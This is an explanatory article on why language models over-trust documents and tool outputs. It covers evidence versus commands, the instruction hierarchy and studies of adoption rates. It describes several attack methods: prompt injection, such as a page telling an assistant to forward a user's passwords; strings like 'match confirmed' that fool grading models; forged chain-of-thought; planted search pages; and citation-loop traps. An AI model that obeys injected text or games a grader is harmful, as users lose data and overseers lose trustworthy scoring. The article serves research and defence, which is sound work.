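# Why language models over-trust reliable inputs, and how attackers exploit it

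## What reaches a language model, and what it means to rely on it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. All the text the model has available when it produces the next token is its context. In a plain conversation, the context is mostly the user's messages and the model's replies. In a search assistant or a coding agent, much of it comes from web pages, files, program output and reports written by other models. People supply this material because the model does better with it, and most of it is usually right. Sometimes a piece of it is wrong or an attacker has forged it, and models often use it anyway.

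### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant with web search who the chancellor of Germany is. Before the user types anything, the context already contains general instructions written by the company that runs the assistant, and a list of the tools the model may use. A tool is a program the model can call for a specific job, such as fetching a web page or running code. The list gives each tool's name, a description of what it does and the format for calling it. The user's question is added after the list.

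Because the model cannot open a browser, it writes the name of the search tool and a query in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs the search and appends the results, called the tool return, to the context. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how agents (models that act through tools, often over many steps) handle tools that return false information. In their search task, each call returned up to five results, each with a title, a web address and some content, and the model could search again with another query. They also tested a code executor and a sub-agent, a second model that read a long document and returned a five-sentence summary to the first model, which never saw the document.

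Many models reason in writing before they answer. In this chain of thought, a model might note that two results name the same person, that a third is older, and that it should rely on the newest. It then writes its answer, which is often all the user sees.

Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to a question. A model can do this through a tool call, but some applications look up the documents themselves and paste them into the context under a heading before the model starts writing. A user can also paste in the same documents by hand. A channel is the route text takes into the context, and the same false sentence can arrive through any channel.

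The model receives text from every channel as one continuous stream of tokens. The software puts tags around each stretch of text to mark its role, meaning who it comes from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (the customer who built the application), user, assistant (the model) and tool. Models that reason in writing have a further tag for the chain of thought. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers intend a model to treat text with each label. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a reply. Assistant text is the model's own output. Reasoning text is the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. Tool text is outside material, which the model should use but never obey.

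The application sets these tags, so a web page cannot change its label from tool to user, but it can contain a sentence that reads exactly like something a user would type. A correct tag also doesn't guarantee who wrote the message. OpenAI, for example, lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

The grader used in training also matters, although users of the finished assistant never encounter it. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For the chancellor question, the grader could be a program that compares the final answer with a reference. For tasks without a single right answer, it could be a person or another language model.

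*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) shows a typical prompt for a grader of this last kind. It contains a question, a reference answer and the candidate's response, and asks for a verdict of correct or incorrect. Like the search assistant, the grading model must therefore judge text from a party with an interest in the result. The context of the model under training may also contain a reward hint, which is text that suggests which output the grader will score highly, such as a file with the tests that the model's code must pass.

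### Evidence and commands

A language model can accept an input as evidence or as a command. Suppose an assistant's web search returns a page that names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, which was true until May 2025. If the assistant repeats the claim, it has accepted the text as evidence. Suppose the page also contains an instruction for AI assistants to search the user's email for passwords and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant does so, it has accepted the text as a command. We can call these two effects "believing" and "obeying", whatever happens inside the model.

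Believing a web page's claims and following its instructions need different remedies. A rule against following instructions in web pages doesn't stop a search assistant from relying on the sentence about Scholz, because the assistant's job is to answer from web pages. Checking facts against a second source does little about the line on passwords, which contains no fact to check.

In practice, attackers use false evidence and unauthorised commands together. Gros and Gleave used language models to search for strings that would make a grading model pass a response with no solution in it. The strings they found typically repeated the desired verdict, then either claimed that someone had already checked the response ("match confirmed") or gave an order ("you must output"). The claim is false evidence and the order is an unauthorised command, and the attacker needs only one of them to work.

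Prompt injection means placing instructions, such as the line on passwords, in content that a model reads, so that the model obeys them as if an authorised party had given them. Spoofing means making text look as if it came from a source the model relies on. Spoofed text need not contain an instruction; a forged calculator result with a wrong number is one example. Ye and colleagues even forged the model's own reasoning by writing text in the style of its chain of thought and placing it in user messages and web pages.

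### Reliance and how to count it

Relying on an input means letting it determine the answer or the action. This isn't wrong in itself. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2024 will have learned that Olaf Scholz is Germany's chancellor, and it should rely on search results that name his successor instead. Over-reliance means relying on an input more than its reliability warrants.

When a search tool and a model's memory disagree, the model does best to follow whichever is more often right on that kind of question. Suppose the tool gives the right answer to 95 questions in 100, memory gives the right answer to 80 in 100, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the tool will be right and memory wrong on 190, while memory will be right and the tool wrong on 40, so the model should follow the tool when they disagree. Now take questions so familiar that memory is right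 99 times in 100. The tool will be right and memory wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000, and the reverse will happen on about 50, so the model should keep its own answer. In general, if the tool is right with probability p and memory with probability q, only the tool is right with probability p(1 − q), and only memory is right with probability q(1 − p). The first is larger exactly when p is larger than q.

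Calibrated reliance rises and falls with how likely the input is to be right in the case at hand. An average record is only the starting point, because the 95 in 100 describes ordinary searches and does not carry over to a page that an attacker wrote to mislead the model. Reliance should also depend on the content. Yang and colleagues planted three kinds of false answer in search results. For a question about the name of the German chancellor, these were a plausible name (Scholz), an answer to an unrelated question (the number 11) and an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave"). All three arrived through the same tool with the same record, but a model with calibrated reliance would treat them very differently because a number, for example, is not a plausible name for a chancellor.

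Yang and colleagues use two rates to measure reliance on planted content. One, the adoption rate, is the share of cases in which the final answer contains the false value, counting only cases where a tool returned that value. Suppose researchers plant a false value for each of 100 questions, and the model's searches return it for 90 of them. If 54 of those 90 final answers contain it, the adoption rate is 60%.

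That figure alone does not establish over-reliance, because people give models tools to supply information the models lack. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, which Yang and colleagues define as correct in at least two of three separate attempts. If the model passes this test on 50 of the 90 questions, and its final answer contains the false value on 20 of those 50, the override rate is 40%. On the other 40 questions, it adopts the false value 34 times, or 85%, but it has no reliable answer of its own to compare with the search result. The override rate is the better sign of over-reliance, but it is imperfect because a model may have good reason to prefer a fresh search result to a correct memory when the fact changes from month to month.

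The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. If an attacker's string is judged "correct" on 45 of 60 questions, the rate is 75%. The rate depends on what the researchers count as success. In one test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to steal a file of secrets, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. When Gros and Gleave's grading models scored responses from 1 to 10, the researchers counted any score of 5 or more as a success.

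The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Gros and Gleave gave their automated attackers seven rounds to improve each string against a given prompt layout, with feedback after every round. They then tested the best string on questions the attackers had not used. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack.

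### What developers ask of their models

The main rule developers have adopted is the instruction hierarchy, in which some roles outrank others and tool returns have no authority to give commands. Developers write this rule down and train models to follow it. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI puts its fixed "root" rules at the top, where no message can override them. System messages rank next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool messages, quoted text, images and the assistant's own earlier messages are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority".

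Under this rule, instructions in a model's previous output carry no authority, but the model still continues from that output and normally treats it as sound. Forged reasoning can therefore do damage if the model mistakes it for a conclusion it has already reached.

OpenAI tells its models to treat any instruction inside untrusted data as information. In one example, a model is asked whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it is definitely not spam, but the model should still classify it as spam. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in marked blocks or a structured data format, and warns that it can otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions.

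An important exception to the rule is that a user can delegate authority to a tool return, even without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this clarification among the changes of October 2025. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user is likely to know about that text and control it. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI revised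 the Model Spec again in August 2026, and its summary mentions new guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the rule on untrusted data.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a similar approach with fewer rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users) from "conversational inputs" such as tool results, documents and search results. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and then act on what its principals want. The same rule applies to reports from Claude's own sub-agents.

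The constitution also covers a simple kind of spoofing, in which unverified text in the user's turn is presented as coming from Anthropic or the business that deployed Claude. Claude should be wary of giving such text more trust than it gives the user. It can be less wary of a request to be more cautious, since it would follow that request from a user anyway.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to use judgement when handling evidence, as opposed to commands. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This advice is usually sensible, but it leaves a gap that Yang and colleagues tested. When a normally good tool gives a plausible wrong answer, there is no clear evidence of a fault.

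Other companies publish less. Gros and Gleave note that Meta expects its latest model to follow the instruction hierarchy, and that many providers appear to have no public document on the subject. Because those providers accept the same message format as OpenAI, application developers might reasonably assume the same ranking applies.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents intend, and researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it. Some argue that models defer too much because the documents and tool results in their training data were almost always right. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the speaker by how a text sounds and give too little weight to its role tag. They test this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Others blame reinforcement learning, which they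 say teaches models to look for signs of how the grader will score them and to follow those signs. A fourth group argues that security should not depend on the model's judgement and that the surrounding software should limit what a deceived model can do.

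## How often models pass on wrong documents and tool results

Language models often pass on false information from documents and tools, but reported rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%, depending on the test. An explanation of over-reliance has to account for that range as well as the high rates. Researchers first studied what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training because of the opposite worry, that models ignored the documents people gave them.

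### From ignoring documents to deferring to them

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took passages that each contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer throughout with a different name, date or number. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

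The memorisation ratio covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. It is p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of edited passages on which the model still gave the original answer and p_s is the share on which it gave the substitute. A ratio of 0 means that the model followed the edited passage every time it gave one of these two answers, and a ratio of 1 means that it never did.

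Longpre and colleagues' main model was T5, which is small by today's standards. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on questions people had typed into Google, and up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. Larger models gave the original answer more often. Models gave it less often when the training passages always contained the answer, which they think taught the model to trust the passage.

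Longpre and colleagues counted the original answer as the mistake, because a system that looks things up should report what it finds, and one that answers from memory will be wrong once the facts change. They added edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, so that the model learned to answer "Taiwan". On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions with genuine passages rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. They did see one benefit in the model's earlier tendency to keep its original answer. When a word replaced a number, which makes the passage obviously wrong, the model did so at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

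In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that, contrary to the accepted view, large language models readily followed a document that contradicted their memory if it was coherent and convincing. When the context held evidence on both sides, the models tended to favour whatever agreed with their memory.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the document was. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and gave six models one document per question. They multiplied numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to varying degrees, for example from Bob Green to "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface". When their own answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models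 adopted an error less often when it was large or when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

The models were less likely to make the opposite error of rejecting a correct document. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, all six models kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. Deferring to correct documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7%, when it answered from memory, to 94.1%. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates do not describe ordinary use, because they planted far more errors than a normal search would return.

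### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

In ClashEval, the researchers chose the document. An agent decides whether to search, what to ask and whether to check the result, which might help it catch more errors. Yang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families.

For web search, the researchers used 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries and received real search results that another language model had rewritten to support the planted false answer. The researchers dropped any result that still contained the right answer, so searching again only turned up more support for the false one.

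The sub-agent task used 45 documents: 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers published after the models' training data ended. The agent had to summarise three of them and could request a short summary of each from the sub-agent. In one version, the researchers replaced a central claim in the sub-agent's summary with a false one. For example, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the altered summary described the transformer as using convolution instead of attention. In the other version, the researchers kept all the true claims and added a false one.

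The agent had a code executor to help with 300 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of six operations. The researchers multiplied or divided every number that the agent's program printed by 1 + p/100. For small errors, p was between 1 and 100, so the result was off by a factor of up to 2. For large errors, p was between 101 and 10,000, so the result was off by a factor of about 2 to 101. In half the problems, they also reversed the sign.

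A program scored the arithmetic answers, and a language model judged the others. On 200 sampled search answers, the judge model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 98.5% of the time about whether the agent had adopted the false value. The table gives averages across the 14 models. A "plausible error" is a believable wrong answer in search, a replaced claim from the sub-agent, or a small numerical error from the code executor.

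| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate, plausible error | Override rate, plausible error | Adoption rate, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added false claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

None of the models resisted errors from all three tools. When the search tool returned plausible errors, the models adopted between 41.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 83.4% (GPT-5.4 nano) of them. Models that resisted errors from one tool did not necessarily resist them from another. For example, Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the small numerical errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. Models even included unrelated tool results, such as the number 11 as the name of the German chancellor, in their final answers about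 one time in eight.

### How much of this is over-reliance

The adoption rates alone do not answer that question, because in the summarising task only the sub-agent supplied information about the documents, and a model has little else to go on when it summarises a paper that appeared after its training. Adoption was accordingly higher for the new papers (55.4%) than for the old ones (24.0%). The override rate leaves out most such cases, but it still averaged 56.4% in search.

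Doubts about whether a remembered fact is still current explain little of this, since the rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for fast-changing ones. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that flew to space in 1949 without going into orbit. The agreement among the false results is a better excuse, since a person who remembered Laika but found only pages naming Albert II might well give in too. The 56.4% rate therefore applies when every page is wrong in the same way, and a single bad page among good ones should do less damage.

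A working code executor almost never gets a multiplication wrong, while the models solved 85.3% of the problems by themselves, so a model with no other information should follow the executor when they disagree. But it should reject a result that is visibly wrong. The models adopted 56.3% of the small errors that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They also adopted wrong results much less often on addition (13.0%) than on logarithms (57.1%), where errors are less obvious. However, they adopted about a quarter of the results that were wrong by a factor of two or more, and the rate was nearly as high (22.7%) on problems they could solve unaided. Adopting these large errors is stronger evidence of over-reliance than adopting the small ones.

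Yang and colleagues gave seven models 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts, one question per text. The agent never saw the text, but it could ask a sub-agent for a report of eight to ten sentences, in which the researchers had changed the one sentence that decided the answer. The agents adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time, and the report overrode 91.9% of the answers they had got right without it. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses, because without the report the agents chose the right option only 40.3% of the time. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that guesses will get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of questions. The agents also had good reason to trust the report, since they couldn't see the text and a correct report raised their accuracy to 99.2%.

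Errors also compound when an agent uses several tools. In another test, six models had to look up a fact about a book, find the matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. They used either search or a sub-agent for the fact, and the code executor for the calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models solved over 98% of the 54 problems. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with the sub-agent. With search, the models adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If they resisted each error independently, they would avoid both in about 18% of cases (0.374 × 0.473), close to the observed 19.8%. The same calculation for the sub-agent gives about 23%.

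When the models passed on a false result from the code executor, their reasoning often included doubts about it. The same false number rarely misled them when it came in the user's message. Four frontier models adopted about half of the plausible errors in search results. Extra instructions, reliability labels and further training helped only modestly, if at all.

### Why other tests give lower rates

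A month later, *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower override rates for some models. The researchers turned off live search and tested 15 systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without documents. They changed one statement in one passage to support a particular wrong answer. They then compared an instruction that allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge when a document conflicted with it and one that told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even when they seemed mistaken.

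On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, seven commercial models gave the planted answer 8% to 13% of the time under the first instruction and 20% to 25% under the second, depending on where the false statement appeared in the passage. Four smaller open models gave it 22% to 28% of the time under the first instruction and 34% to 43% under the second. Four search agents trained with reinforcement learning gave it most often, at 36% to 40% and 44% to 52%, though Zhou and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Across all 15 systems, the false statement was most misleading near the end of the passage.

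The gap between 8% and the 56.4% that Yang and colleagues found in search has several possible causes. Zhou and colleagues tested different models, used familiar trivia, edited a single statement and, in the milder condition, told the models that they could disagree with the documents. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The higher rates under the strict instruction are not clear evidence of over-reliance, because a model that was told to put the documents first is following instructions when it does so. But the comparison does show that one sentence in the prompt can double the rate at which a commercial model abandons a correct answer.

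### Planted documents

Researchers introduced the errors described so far to measure how models respond. An attacker can choose the question, the wording and the number of copies. In document poisoning, an attacker places false documents where a model's search will find them, either on the open web or in a retrieval store (the collection of documents an application searches for the model). The false text doesn't need to contain instructions, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect against it.

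Getting the text in front of the model is harder in some applications than in others. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judge the risk to be highest where agents pick third-party tools by their descriptions or where users can contribute to a retrieval store. They judge it to be lower for web search, since an attacker must first get a page to rank well, and lowest for closed systems with a fixed set of tools.

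Their own experiments skip this step and test what happens once the attacker controls some of what the tools return. They built a program called Potemkin, which sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results before they reach the agent. The altered results arrive in the usual format, and the agent has no other source to check them against. The main experiments covered five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in more than 11,000 runs.

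The first kind of attack was ordinary document poisoning. The agents judged 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset after retrieving ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. Zhan and colleagues measured the "drift rate", the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent gave none. Without an attack, the drift rate was 7.9%. One false passage in ten raised it to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. False passages can therefore mislead the agents without being a majority, and the first one caused most of the increase. This makes it harder to attribute the high rates in Yang and colleagues' search test entirely to the results all agreeing.

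The drift rate also depended on the style of the planted text. It was 54.8% for passages in the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% for formal text full of citations and statistics, and 36.9% for vague, gossipy text. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept text that openly tries to persuade, but they did not test this explanation.

They also report that agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased with hedges such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of the same claims phrased confidently. An attacker could exploit this by restating a true finding tentatively. But the figures for individual models are consistent with only about 15 claims per condition, so the difference may reflect only a few verdicts.

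### Invented references

The second kind of attack targeted agents' actions rather than their beliefs. Zhan and colleagues took a real network of 9,878 scientific papers, linked by their references, and added invented papers that cited one another in loops. An agent following references could go round a loop until it had used up its ten tool calls. The attack only required the agent to treat a listed reference as worth opening, not to accept a false claim or obey an instruction.

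On average, agents entered a trap in 59.1% of runs and, after entering one, spent 55% of their steps on invented papers. Agents fell for convincing fakes, attributed to prestigious journals, in 55.4% of runs, and even for obviously suspicious ones in 26.4%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered a trap in about 95% of runs, compared with 25.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Llama 3 had the lowest attack success rate, at 5.6%, but it retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. A low rate can simply mean that an agent hardly uses its tools, so Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested.

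The paper concludes that resisting false content and avoiding false references are separate abilities. A statistical model trained to predict which false passages would succeed did little better than chance at predicting which traps would, and vice versa. The paper also claims that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but its results do not support this. Among five newer models tested later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had both the lowest drift rates (26.3% and 39.1%) and the lowest rates of entering traps (58.0% and 51.1%). With half of the passages false, the newer models' average drift rate was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older five. The newer models still entered traps in 72.7% of runs, though they wasted fewer steps there.

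### False pages and live chatbots

People have changed the answers of public chatbots without special access to any tool. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described a test in which he posted an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write and included an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results repeated the claim, but Claude did not.

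Germain had picked an easy target. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so his page had no real competition, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that competition matters. Southern (2026) describes it in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most of the other topics failed to catch on. An invented concept, like an invented contest, has no honest pages to compete with the false one. Zhan and colleagues' false passages did well against honest competition, but they were guaranteed a place among the ten passages that the agent retrieved.

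Attackers can also work in groups. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false stories to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Commercial manipulation is more routine. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT answered questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

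A test of shopping advice gives a rough idea of how often chatbots pass on bad pages in ordinary use. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site, such as one impersonating a real shop, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These rates are not comparable with adoption rates, because they include answers for which the chatbot may never have come across a risky site. When the chatbots showed a risky site, they recommended it as a place to shop in 57% of answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned the shopper away in 9%.

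## First view: reliance is learned from inputs that were almost always right

One explanation for over-reliance is that models learned to defer to documents and tools because deferring almost always led to the right answer in training. On this view, a model has learned how much weight to give each kind of input, and it repeats a false search result because relying on search results usually worked before.

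Developers have good reasons to train on inputs that work. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that, of the factors it compared, the document collection had the largest effect on how well search agents performed after training. When the collection lacked the documents needed to answer a question, a model could earn its reward by guessing from memory. The study treats such cases as noise and offers a repaired collection. Tests of tool use are similarly biased, since most of them, as Yang and colleagues point out, check whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly but assume the tool returns the truth. A model can therefore go through training and testing with little chance to learn what a bad result looks like.

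### A worked example

This example extends the earlier comparison of a search tool with a model's memory, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements. Suppose the model is right with probability p = 0.80 when it answers from memory (p now stands for the model, not the tool), the tool is right with probability t = 0.99, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that nothing else distinguishes a correct tool result from a wrong one.

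Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 792, only the tool is right on 198, only the model is right on 8, and neither is right on 2. The model cannot tell the 198 from the 8. It can only choose how often to follow the tool when the two disagree. If it does so in a share d of cases, its accuracy is

pt + d·t(1 − p) + (1 − d)·p(1 − t) = p + d(t − p).

The three terms on the left cover the questions that both the tool and the model get right, those only the tool gets right, and those only the model gets right. Accuracy is linear in d, so when the two disagree, the model does best by always following the tool if t is greater than p, and never following it if t is less than p. With the numbers above, following the tool in half of disagreements gives 89.5% accuracy, and following it in all of them gives 99%.

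The size of the gap between t and p doesn't affect the best policy, so even a small difference in reliability produces all-or-nothing behaviour. The model would defer as completely to a tool that is right 81% of the time as to one that is right 99% of the time.

Complete deference also reduces accuracy very little. A perfect judge, who picked the right answer whenever the model or the tool had it, would score 99.8%. A model that always defers to the tool loses only (1 − t)p, or 0.8 percentage points, so training has little to correct.

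If an attacker falsifies 30% of the tool's returns, always deferring to it gives an accuracy of 0.70 × 0.99 = 69.3%, which is worse than having no tool. The perfect judge would still score 93.9%.

| Policy | Ordinary returns | 30% of returns falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the model's own answer | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Always follow the tool | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| Perfect judge | 99.8% | 93.9% |

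Never checking the tool now loses 24.6 points, up from 0.8, but the model learned its policy when the loss was 0.8. Deferring to the tool becomes worse than ignoring it once the attacker falsifies more than about 19% of the results.

Real models usually have some evidence about whether a return is correct, such as its plausibility or their confidence in their own answer. The same rule then applies separately to each kind of case, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that models adopted fewer errors when they were more confident in their own answer.

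When a model has only weak signs of whether an input is right, it may defer to that input almost completely. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave a small Qwen model a classifier that sorted scientific papers by subject, and the model's answers matched the classifier's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The classifier was often wrong, but it beat the model's unaided answers in every group of papers, so deferring was sensible on average. Wang and Vemuri estimate that using the available signs, such as the classifier's confidence, could have recovered only a sixth to a third of the gain from always choosing the best method.

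### Deference as a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

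A language model may learn the shortcut "give the answer in the document" instead of the intended rule, which is closer to "give the answer that the evidence supports". When documents are reliable, both rules lead to the same answer on almost every question, so a test that uses only reliable documents cannot show which one the model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't remove shortcuts, because the misleading patterns are still there at scale. If so, training on more good documents would not remove this one.

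Models also learn shortcuts for choosing which passages to use. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, measured how well features of a passage predicted whether Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters would answer from it. During supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, the models became more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. In the one model they followed step by step, accuracy did not improve as these preferences grew. An attacker can easily write a false passage with all three features.

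A later stage of training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, removed the preferences in one Llama model but strengthened some of them in another. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. A preference generally grew if the preferred answers had more of the feature than the rejected ones, though this pattern was less consistent when the task was to check claims.

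### How training data sets the balance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each giving a date and place of birth, a university and a subject of study. When each document described a person only once, the model memorised the facts but never learned to use a passage in its context. It learned to do both when documents described each person twice in different words. But this model consistently followed a passage that contradicted what it had memorised, even though it gave the memorised answer a probability of 99.8% when there was no passage.

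The researchers then changed 1% of the facts in the first description, so that they no longer matched the second. Early in training, the model still followed passages over its memory, but it gradually came to prefer its memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors limit how reliable copying can be, and that the model switches once its memory is more accurate than copying. This matches the rule in the worked example. If the text never contradicts itself, t is 1 and no memory can do better. With 1% errors, t is about 0.99, while the model eventually gave its memorised facts an average probability of 0.997.

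The errors also made the model worse at using passages about unfamiliar people. By the end of training, it could answer only 31.5% of questions about them from a passage that contained the answers. It had seen everyone in the training data equally often and rarely needed the passages any more. When the researchers made a few people common and most people rare, as on the web, this figure rose to 84.0%. The model then learned to rely on its memory over passages for the most common people, but kept following passages for the rarest. Uneven frequencies without the errors did not produce this pattern, so the model needed training in which both the passages and its memory were sometimes unreliable.

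Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released versions saved throughout training. Earlier versions tended to follow the context, and later ones tended to follow their memory. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, shifted the models back toward the context. When context and memory conflicted, Pythia-6.9B followed the context 5.3% of the time before tuning and 77.7% afterwards. For OLMo-7B, the figure rose from 38.9% to 71.6%.

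Other studies of instruction tuning found the opposite. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with their tuned versions. When the prompt contained a one-sentence falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the untuned models followed it 64.5% to 87.0% of the time and the tuned ones 22.0% to 36.9%. But when the prompt contained a coherent passage about Messi's NBA career, the tuned models followed it 87.8% to 99.2% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that untuned models were generally at least as easy to sway as tuned ones, though Qwen3-8B was an exception.

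Differences between tuning datasets probably explain the disagreement. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples that depend on the context were rare in three such datasets, so models learned to give the user's text less weight. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with supporting text came to rely on it more and on their own knowledge less.

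The balance can even change direction within one round of tuning. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that reliance on context first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to examples in which the context repeats what the model already knows. At first, the model makes its largest errors on examples where the context is essential, so it learns to use the context. Later, it can reduce its remaining errors on examples where the context is redundant by using its memory.

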